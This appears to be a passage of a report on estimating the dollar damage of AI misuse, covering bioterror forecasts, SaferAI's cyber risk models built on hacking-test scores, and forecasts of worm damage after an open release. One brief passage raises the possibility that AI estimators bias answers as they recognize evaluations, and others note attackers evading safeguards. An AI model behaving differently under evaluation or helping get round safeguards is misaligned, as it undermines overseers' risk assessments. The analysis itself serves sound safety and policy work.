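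Taken literally, that result should have moved the forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists almost the same question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median answer was still 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The two panels were different, but the comparison suggests that the first overrated what passing the test would mean, or that the second hadn't taken the result into account.

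### From probability to dollars

To convert the forecast into money, an estimator needs the number of deaths and a cost for each:

Added damage per year = increase in probability × deaths × cost per death

The virology condition raises the yearly probability by 1.2 percentage points. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths, that adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. If each death is valued at $10 million, a common American value of a statistical life, the added damage is $12 billion a year.

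Both of the other inputs could be much higher. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a central figure of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, and values each death at about $8 million. Pandemics also do damage beyond the deaths. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, nearly half of it in lost output. They assumed 625,000 deaths, so the total comes to about $26 million per death. However, using lower values for deaths in poorer countries might bring the worldwide average down to about $2 million.

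| Deaths in the epidemic | $2 million per death | $8 million per death | $26 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2.4 billion | $9.6 billion | $31 billion |
| 2.5 million | $60 billion | $240 billion | $780 billion |
| 10 million | $240 billion | $960 billion | $3.1 trillion |

The largest figure is 1,300 times the smallest, even though all of them use the same probability. The corner figures are less plausible than the middle ones. Lost output depends on how people and governments react and doesn't rise in proportion to deaths, so the $26 million is particularly doubtful for 10 million deaths.

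Righetti built a separate bottom-up estimate by multiplying the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesize a virus like influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning. The yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave figures that imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion.

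These figures are medians of simulated results. Righetti's 90% range with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results are roughly lognormal, the means are about four times the medians, which raises the added damage from about $100 billion a year to about $400 billion. A decision based on expected damage should use the means, though they depend heavily on the least certain part of the distribution.

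### The forecasters' record

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most participants in the 2025 biorisk study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, about five years later than it did. Forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites Nate Silver's prediction that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. It also cites Tyler Cowen's prediction of one or two years, which looks much closer.

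Experts have, by contrast, overestimated how much AI helps people. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though with groups this small the ranking could be partly luck. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of the chance of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

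Raising every damage estimate to correct for the first error would therefore be a mistake. A panel that expects AI to pass a test later than it does may still be too ready to assume that passing it leads to harm. Conditional questions help with the first problem because a developer can measure what its model can do, so nobody has to guess when AI will reach that level. Trials like this one are almost the only way to check whether passing a test leads to harm. The panel expected that if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%.

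AI systems can now do some of this forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on another benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgment that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

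The ForecastBench result calls for some caution because the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. The forecasters could also see a market price on many of its questions. *The copier line* found that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown, so a system could do well on those questions by mostly copying it. No market prices the damage from an unreleased model. The Metaculus questions also resolve within months, while an estimate of release damage depends on a comparison with a world nobody will observe.

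Even so, AI forecasters would be useful on a panel. They can answer hundreds of detailed conditional questions in an afternoon, which no human expert will do, and Murray and colleagues use them as estimators after checking them against people. But models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent experts. Adding more doesn't reliably improve the forecast either. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison, the team fell 12 points behind the professionals.

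## A model of attack steps driven by AI test scores

An expert who gives a single figure for the damage a release would do has to combine judgments about how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much each success would cost. The nonprofit SaferAI asks about each of these separately and combines the answers by computer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its risk models convert an AI system's scores on two hacking tests into an expected loss in dollars per year.

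### Nine kinds of attack

The team combined lists of attackers, targets and methods, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical to others. The list of attackers follows RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the best state agencies.

| Scenario | Attacker | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Gets into a small firm's email by phishing and changes the account details on a real invoice |
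| Data theft | One to three people with about $10,000 | Buys stolen passwords, copies a clinic's or law firm's data and threatens to publish it |
| Access sales | One to three people with about $10,000 | Infects small firms with password-stealing software and sells the passwords |
| Service flooding | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloads a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
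| Ransomware, small firm | About ten professionals with $1 million | Enters through a flaw in an internet-facing application, then copies and encrypts the data |
| Ransomware, large firm | About ten professionals with $1 million | Does the same to a firm with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Sabotage, regional power company | A leading state hacking unit | Cuts power to tens of thousands of customers |
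| Sabotage, multi-state power company | A leading state hacking unit | Cuts power to about a million customers |
| Espionage | A top state hacking unit | Steals weapons designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The team also kept only attacks that it expected AI to help with, so the average uplift across the nine scenarios isn't a valid estimate of the uplift across all cybercrime.

### The baseline for one scenario

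Every scenario has the four factors in the formula for marginal damage: the number of attackers (N), the number of attempts each makes per year (a), the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the damage from a successful attempt (L). Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

For ransomware against small firms, they began with about 700 "affiliates," who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They took about 200 of these to be ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40% of the groups target firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws:

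200 × 40% × 40% × 29% ≈ 9 groups, which they round to 10

Each group makes 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% succeed. A success costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't. Rounding the damage per success to $0.8 million and multiplying the four factors gives about $102 million a year.

The team checked this against what gangs are known to earn. At these values, ten groups with 100 members in total collect about $20 million in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people working as affiliates earned at the same rate, ransoms would total $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024, which suggests the order of magnitude is right. But the 90% range for the number of groups runs from 1 to 40, so this factor alone could make the baseline ten times too high or four times too low.

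The scenario also covers only a very small part of cybercrime. GovAI's estimate of what cybercrime costs businesses and the public sector is about 2,000 times larger than the scenario's estimated damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the change in total cyber risk would take many more scenarios.

### Stages of an attack

The chance of success comes from dividing the attack into stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior, has 14 of them, including initial access, lateral movement (spreading to other machines on the network) and exfiltration (copying data out). Each risk model uses the stages at which a failure would end the attack:

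p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each term is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the stage before. In the small-firm baseline, initial access succeeds 60% of the time, execution 50%, privilege escalation 70%, lateral movement 65% and impact (encrypting the files) 80%. An attack gets through all five stages 11% of the time, and the remaining stages reduce that to 6.4%.

Sometimes an attacker can try two methods at a stage and needs only one to work. If the methods succeed independently 40% and 30% of the time, the stage succeeds 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58% of the time.

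Treating every stage as either a success or a failure loses some information. For example, an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as a full success, even though the traces may make later stages harder.

### How test scores enter

A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that point to it. The arrows in SaferAI's networks start from the hardest task that the AI can solve in each of two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

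Every other factor depends on one of the two tests. In the small-firm scenario, the number of groups, their attempts and the early stages depend on BountyBench, while lateral movement, encryption and damage depend on Cybench. Experts estimate each factor assuming that attackers have an AI that can solve a particular task and every easier one.

Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of persuasion, so they tied ransom negotiation to Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. They concede that ransom size may not depend on either test.

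The team also had to improvise a way to turn a real score into a "hardest task". The best BountyBench result it had came from OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model. Codex had found five flaws, which the team's difficulty ranking placed 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. Experts were therefore estimating the effects of an AI that could solve a different set of tasks from the one tested.

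### From ranges to a distribution of losses

The experts gave a best guess and a range for every factor, following the IDEA protocol. The team fitted a curve to each answer.

It modeled probabilities with beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For example, if an expert thinks a stage's most likely success rate is 60%, with a 90% range from 35% to 80%, a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5 matches that estimate and has a mean of 58%.

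For quantities such as the number of groups or the cost of recovery, the team used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. With a most likely value of m:

Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anything from 0 to 50, the mean is (0 + 4 × 10 + 50) / 6 = 15. The mean is well above the most likely value because the range extends much further above 10 than below it.

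A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. After 100,000 rounds, the results form a distribution for the yearly damage. Each round uses only one expert's curves so that it doesn't mix an optimist's attack rate with a pessimist's damage figure.

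### A worked example

Suppose an attack has ten necessary stages and each succeeds 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. If AI raises each stage's success rate to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, so a modest improvement at each stage makes the attack 3.2 times as likely to succeed.

If AI also brings in 1.5 times as many attackers, who each make 1.2 times as many attempts and do 1.1 times as much damage per success, expected damage rises by a factor of:

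3.2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 6.4

A baseline of $100 million a year becomes about $640 million, so AI adds $540 million.

Murray and colleagues divide the credit for such a rise using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, so each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own gain. Here the chance of success gets 63% of the credit, the number of attackers 22%, attempts 10% and damage 5%.

Small errors compound in the same way as small gains. Few experts could reliably tell an 88% chance of success at each stage from a 90% chance, but if the true figure with AI is 88%, the attack succeeds 28% of the time and the estimate of total damage falls by a fifth.

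### What the risk models found

With AI at the level of late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks chosen from both tests. At the 2025 level, expected damage increased most for invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI could already write personalized emails and research the recipients.

No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks bring more attention from the police.

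The team paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let the same attackers go after bigger victims. In the ransomware scenarios, AI mostly didn't have this effect. Successful attacks on small firms rose a lot, while those on large firms rose only modestly, which fits CSIS's expectation that small firms will bear the heaviest losses. The power company scenarios gave mixed results.

For ransomware against small firms, the simulation gave these yearly losses:

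| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest chosen tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The team measures the uplift from AI of 2025 by dividing the simulated mean damage with that AI by the simulated baseline mean. The difference between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure this uplift, because the baseline figure is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose mean is much higher.

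The percentiles show how unsure the estimators are about the average yearly loss. They don't give the loss in an unusually bad year, so this table can't serve as an exceedance curve.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on ransomware against small firms. Even for that, each expert had to make 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), give a range and a reason for each, and then do a second round.

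For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the small-firm scenario, so their estimates could be compared directly with those of human experts.

Their probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total uplift were much larger, in some cases by more than ten times.

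Such a large gap can arise because the estimates are multiplied together. If simulated experts give estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage that are each half of what human experts give, their total is one-eighth as large. Even small differences in the probabilities could matter, since answers 6% lower at each of ten stages would nearly halve the overall chance of success.

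The finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios comes from estimators that gave much lower answers than people did in the one case where both took part. But the human estimates had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline the team had provided and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The human distribution had a heavy tail, with a few very high answers pulling its mean above the middle half of the results. Expert forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

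The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly only because the five characters were too similar.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging about simulated panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the panels' estimates and known test results. But estimates that were all 70% too low would still correlate perfectly with the true values. A high correlation is enough for ranking risks, but a damage estimate in dollars must also be close to the true amount.

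*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also raises the problem of circularity, because the estimators are built on the same kind of system as the AI under assessment. These systems might bias the answers as they get better at recognizing evaluations. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of its authors are SaferAI staff. It does not rule out simulated estimates but recommends combining them with human oversight.

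### When AI appears to lower the risk

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI at the 2025 level reduced expected damage. The simulated experts attributed this to unreliable tools slowing down or misleading skilled attackers. That could happen for a while, but attackers can stop using a tool once they find it makes them less effective.

Much of the fall may come from the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. The earlier baseline had a most likely value of 10 groups, a range from 0 to 50 and a mean of 15. If a simulated expert raised the most likely value slightly to 11 to account for AI, and gave a range from 5 to 17, the new mean would be (5 + 44 + 17) / 6 = 11. The most likely value would rise by 10%, but the mean would fall by 27%, only because the new range is narrower and more symmetric.

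Murray and colleagues observed this pattern in both scenarios. It also lowered individual factors in other scenarios, including data theft and service flooding, where increases in other factors hid the effect. The reported uplift is therefore probably too low in more scenarios than the two where its sign looks wrong. Asking simulated experts for a multiplier on the baseline, instead of a new range, might avoid the problem.

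### What a release estimate would have to add

SaferAI's uplift compares attackers who have AI with attackers who have none, but a release decision requires a comparison with the AI that attackers can already get. An analyst could use the network to make that comparison by entering the scores of the best available model, then the scores of the new one, and subtracting the first mean output from the second.

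This method doesn't work well today because the test tasks aren't hard enough. Epoch AI found that leading models already score near the maximum on older hacking tests. Two models that solve the hardest tasks would get the same damage estimate, even if only one could take over a defended network. The results for AI models from late 2025 are out of date, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably too capable for the scale to measure.

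The risk models also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. This is nearly true for open weights but overstates the damage from a hosted model with good safeguards. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get past them in 2025. They suggest multiplying the damage estimate by the probability of access once safeguards improve.

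*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts SaferAI's approach and addresses both problems. It measures ability partly by a 32-step simulated network attack like the one AISI used, which is harder to max out than a set of puzzles. It also multiplies the damage that AI adds by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public hosted access, below 1 for restricted access and potentially above 1 for open weights.

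In an invented example, AI adds $500 million in damage under hosted access. Multiplying that by a factor of 0.1 gives $50 million for restricted access, and multiplying it by a factor of 2 gives $1 billion for open weights. The choice between release options then depends entirely on the factor, and Anterola and colleagues describe their evidence for it as the weakest part of their calculation. All the values they use are their own illustrative judgments.

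SaferAI's version includes the effect of existing security in the baseline success rates, but it leaves out how defenders would respond to improved attackers and any benefit they would get from having the AI themselves. SaferAI's reason is that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Even so, the results include no estimate of B, the loss that defenders avoid because of the release.

Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative that represents defenses as separate variables in the network. It estimates the probability that AI-enabled attacks cross a risk threshold instead of following one attack through its stages. But the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adjusting to each other. A simulation of both sides over time could, but it would need many more uncertain inputs.

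The approach also does not adequately cover very large losses. Every PERT distribution has a maximum, and experts find it hard to include rare disasters when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for the tail as future work, and the approach would need one before anyone used it for worms.

### Errors that move together

Multiplying the stage probabilities doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each probability is conditional on success at the stage before. But errors in the estimates are likely to be correlated, since an AI that turns out to be unexpectedly good at writing malware will probably be good at hiding it too.

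Suppose each of an attack's ten stages has a success rate of either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. If the rates vary independently, the attack succeeds 11% of the time on average. If they are either all 70% or all 90%, it succeeds (0.7¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) / 2 = 19% of the time on average. Assuming independence in the second case would make the estimate of expected damage more than 40% too low.

Drawing from one expert at a time captures some of the links between factors, as does tying several stages to the same test. In replies to the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI team said that statistical tools can model the remaining links, but those links need estimates, and the team wasn't sure that the gain would justify the extra work for experts. The number of links to consider grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 factors have 10 possible links between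 pairs, and 10 factors have 45.

### What the numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but consider the results useful for seeing whether risks are rising or falling and which defenses to prioritize. Even the ranking of scenarios needs some caution, because narrower ranges lowered some estimates more than others.

Their main defense of publishing such uncertain numbers is that explicit numbers show where people disagree. When the human experts discussed how many new ransomware groups AI would create, some argued that skill isn't the main barrier. A newcomer has to be accepted by an established gang, and LockBit, one of the largest, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining anyone. The experts might never have noticed this disagreement about N if they had only called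 the risk "significant". Evidence on how new groups start could help settle it.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites nuclear power as a precedent. The first large study of reactor accident probabilities, published in 1975, drew intense criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected it in 1979. The study stated its assumptions, so reviewers could challenge specific data and modeling choices, and later studies could improve on them. However, a reactor has a known set of parts, and its ways of failing are easier to list in advance than an AI model's.

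The parts of SaferAI's risk models can be tested individually now. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing them with controlled trials in which some novice hackers get an AI model and others don't. If experts expect AI to raise success at initial access from 60% to 75%, but a trial with suitable participants finds no difference, an analyst can correct that stage and rerun the simulation. In the small-firm scenario, that correction would cut the estimated damage with AI by a fifth.

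## A forecast of worm damage under an open release

SaferAI's risk models don't cover worms, although one worm, NotPetya, probably did more damage than any other cyberattack. In a separate GovAI report, Halstead and Righetti estimate how much more damage data-damaging worms would do each year if a particular AI capability became freely available. These worms wipe, encrypt or corrupt the data on large numbers of computers. The estimates come from a small risk model and from direct forecasts by a panel.

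### The condition

The forecast assumes a hypothetical study at the end of 2025, which finds that access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. In the forecast, this term means the most powerful class of exploit, which works on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. Unless stated otherwise, the AI is open-weight and has no safeguards.

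Halstead and Righetti chose this capability because they think it is what most would-be attackers lack. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If tens of thousands of lone professional hackers could make one, the price would have collapsed. Before 2005, when computers were easier to attack, lone hackers probably launched many of the major worms. Since 2009, the only major worms have been WannaCry and NotPetya, both launched within three months after the Shadow Brokers leak.

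The leak is also evidence that building a damaging worm is hard even for someone who already has the exploit, at least if they have to finish before most victims install the patch. As far as anyone knows, no lone hacker or criminal gang used the leaked tools for a worm as damaging as those two. The forecast depends heavily on whether AI would help with the rest of the work as well as with the exploit.

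### Who could attack and who would

The authors divide attackers into RAND's five classes. For each class, they estimate the chance that its members can develop an elite exploit within a year, the chance that they can do everything else a worm requires, and the chance that at least one member would launch a worm if able to. The table gives these estimates for a world where AI gets no better. Each cell lists the authors' estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's.

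| Attackers (estimated number) | Can develop the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (1 million) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| Lone professionals (10,000 to 100,000) | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Ten-person teams (100 to 1,000) | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| Mid-level states (10 to 50) | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
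| Top states (about 5) | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

Everyone agrees that top states can develop these exploits and hobbyists can't. They also agree that, among so many individuals, somebody would be willing. They disagree most about how willing ten-person teams and states would be.

Halstead and Righetti give low figures for these groups because a worm is a poor way to pursue most of their goals. For a gang that wants money, a worm risks drawing the attention of police in dozens of countries. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. North Korea collected only about $250,000 from WannaCry, compared with $81 million from a targeted theft at Bangladesh's central bank. States also risk harming their own companies, as Russia did when NotPetya spread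 there.

The historical record supports the authors' view of top states. They count one data-damaging worm from such a state in 26 years, and these states could probably have launched one at any time in that period. If the chance were 35% a year, the probability of seeing at most one would be about 1 in 5,000. The median expert's 35% is therefore hard to defend unless states have recently become much more willing to launch such worms. The record is less informative about ten-person teams. Some gangs could have launched a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, and none is known to have done so, but these teams also include terrorist groups, which may not care about prosecution.

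### From probabilities to dollars

For each class, the yearly chance of an attack, p, is the product of the three probabilities in its row. The expected damage from the first major attack is then:

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks during the year, and D is the cost of the attack. The forecast includes only the first attack because that attack might frighten companies into improving their security or inspire imitators, and the forecasters had no good way to model either effect.

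With the authors' figures, top states have a 2.9% chance of attacking each year (95% × 100% × 3%), mid-level states have a 1.3% chance, and the other classes add less than 0.1 percentage points. The total is 4.2% a year. The same calculation gives 38% with the experts' medians and 26% with the superforecasters'. Multiplying medians is only a rough check on the report's simulation, which draws from the full ranges. There were two major worms between 2009 and 2025, or about 13% a year. Compared with that rate, the authors' inputs look low and the panel's look high.

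The authors set D themselves because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. They settle on a range of $10 billion to $150 billion in their chapter on damages, but use $1 billion to $150 billion in the simulation of the panel's answers and $10 billion to $100 billion in a later calculation. If each is the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the averages are $54 billion, $39 billion and $40 billion, so the inconsistency matters less than it seems to. At $40 billion per attack, the authors' 4.2% comes to $1.7 billion a year.

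Now suppose the AI arrives and 25% replaces the 0.1% for lone professionals, with nothing else changed. Their chance of attacking becomes:

25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%

Giving lone professionals the exploit adds about $0.65 billion a year to expected damage. If the AI also raises their chance of completing the remaining steps from 8% to 50%, the added damage is about $4 billion a year. With the median expert's figures, the exploit alone would add almost nothing, because that expert gives lone professionals roughly no chance of completing the rest. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that was good at developing exploits would probably be good at the other programming too, which makes the larger figure more plausible.

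The report's simulation estimates an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year across the inputs from the authors, experts and superforecasters. The top of that range is 2% of GovAI's central estimate for all cybercrime. Within each group, the 90% interval for expected damage spans one to two orders of magnitude. The lines in the authors' charts show medians. If the results are lognormal, intervals that wide imply a mean 1.3 to 2.7 times the median.

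The formula leaves out any benefit defenders get from the AI, which makes the increase too large. But it may understate the risk from lone hackers, because it treats either everyone in a class as capable or everyone as incapable. Suppose 30 lone professionals want to launch a worm and 2% of lone professionals can. The formula gives a chance of about 2% that at least one of the 30 is capable. If ability varies from person to person, that chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

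The condition concerns a quarter of hackers, so it is more natural to treat ability as varying from person to person. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better. Thirty willing people may be far too many, since lone hackers launched a destructive worm only about once a year between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was much easier. But even five would give a 10% chance.

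### The direct forecasts

A panel also forecast the damage directly, without using the formula. The survey was run with the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped invite 33 people and pay participants about $700 each on average. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included 13 superforecasters and 8 experts in cybersecurity or AI's effects on it, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. It covered only capability and willingness, over 12 months instead of three, and supplied the panel's figures in the table above. The direct forecasts come from the first wave.

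| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if the condition holds | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if the condition holds | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The median expert expects the chance of a $10 billion worm to rise 3.5-fold, and the median superforecaster expects it to triple. At $40 billion per attack, the expert's forecast would add about $12 billion a year in expected damage and the superforecaster's about $4 billion, close to the range from the risk model.

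The paper converts only the baseline chances into dollars. Its estimates are $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). These work out to about $20 billion per attack. Using that figure would halve the added damage, to $6 billion for the experts and $2 billion for the superforecasters.

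The median expert's forecast of total damage implies that the AI adds $52 billion a year, and the median superforecaster's implies $23 billion. Both figures are several times the model's result.

### Why the totals are so much higher

The totals include every worm in the year, while the model counts only the first. That explains only part of the gap. If attacks are independent, a 41% chance of at least one implies an average of 0.53 attacks a year. At $40 billion each, they would cost $21 billion, far less than $67 billion. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives $6.5 billion, compared with a forecast of $33 billion. Small worms can't make up the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 35% baseline chance of total damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $350 million.

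Most of the remaining difference probably comes from extreme losses. The model's damage range ends at $150 billion, but survey participants estimated the probability of losses as high as $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The median superforecaster put the baseline chance of such a loss at 0.1%, which adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. An answer of 0.01% would have added a tenth as much. The survey team calculated each person's expected damage from these probabilities, and participants could then adjust the result.

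Halstead and Righetti find the panel's baseline totals implausible and give them less weight. Worms have cost around $1 billion a year since 2009, about a tenth of what the panel forecast. They add that small worms are unlikely to account for the difference, because the largest attacks should cause most of the damage.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because 17 years of records would probably not include a once-in-a-century worm even if that worm accounted for most of the expected damage. The authors' separate argument against trillion-dollar worms is the stronger reason to doubt the totals. Anyone who rejects it should also use a higher value for D in the model.

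The panel's answers are also inconsistent in the other direction. With the damage range used in the simulation, a little over half of major worms would cost more than $10 billion. The panel's median answers on capability and willingness therefore imply a yearly chance of such a worm of about 21% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. When asked directly, experts gave 12% and superforecasters gave 5%. The two sets of answers come from different waves, and some of the gap may come from multiplying medians, but the panel clearly didn't have a settled view of the baseline.

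The forecast proportional increases vary less than the dollar amounts. In the forecasts, the AI multiplies the chance of a large worm by 3 to 3.5, and total expected damage by about 3.3 for superforecasters and 4.5 for experts. Multiplying the historical $1 billion a year by three to five gives $2 billion to $4 billion of added damage a year. That seems a better central range than the panel's totals, although its baseline comes from only two attacks.

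### Whose willingness matters

Disagreement about top states changes the baseline a lot but the increase very little, because those states can already launch worms. Even on the median expert's figures, making top states fully capable would raise their chance of attacking only from 32% to 35%.

The increase depends much more on attackers who are willing but not yet able. If AI made mid-level states fully capable, their chance of attacking would rise by less than 3 points by the authors' estimates, 6 points by the superforecasters' and 49 points by the experts'. For ten-person teams, the rise would be about 4 points for the authors, 79 for the superforecasters and 60 for the experts. The condition doesn't specify how much AI would help these groups, but a tool that lets a lone hacker develop an elite exploit would presumably help a team of ten at least as much.

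Better evidence on what gangs and mid-level states want would therefore narrow the forecast more than further work on Russia's or China's abilities. Some of this evidence may already exist in court records and ransomware negotiations. Intelligence agencies probably know more about North Korea's intentions than any survey panel.

### Safeguards and a head start

The first-wave panel also compared open release with hosted access behind safeguards and with a four-month head start for defenders before the developer publishes the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each alternative to make a $10 billion worm less likely. Individual answers varied widely, and some panelists expected little effect.

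Many respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. More capable groups could get around the safeguards, or steal the weights and sell exploits to others. Monitoring might reveal suspicious behavior, but criminals and legitimate researchers look much alike when searching for flaws. How much safeguards help therefore depends partly on the dispute about willingness. Blocking lone hackers removes much of the added risk if they are the main new danger, but much of it remains if ten-person teams are as willing as the superforecasters think.

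Hosted access also makes it harder for honest defenders to use the model, unless the company gives them a separate version. Today, a single company's safeguards would probably reduce damage by less than forecast, because attackers now have much better open-weight models than the scenario assumed.

Critics thought a four-month head start was too short, because defenders have so much software to check and may not know which flaws to repair first. Google's security researchers found that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix serious flaws in 2021. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of patches for widely used software reach users between two weeks and three months after release. Based on these figures from the report, a flaw that defenders find on the first day would be fixed on most machines after roughly 66 to 142 days.

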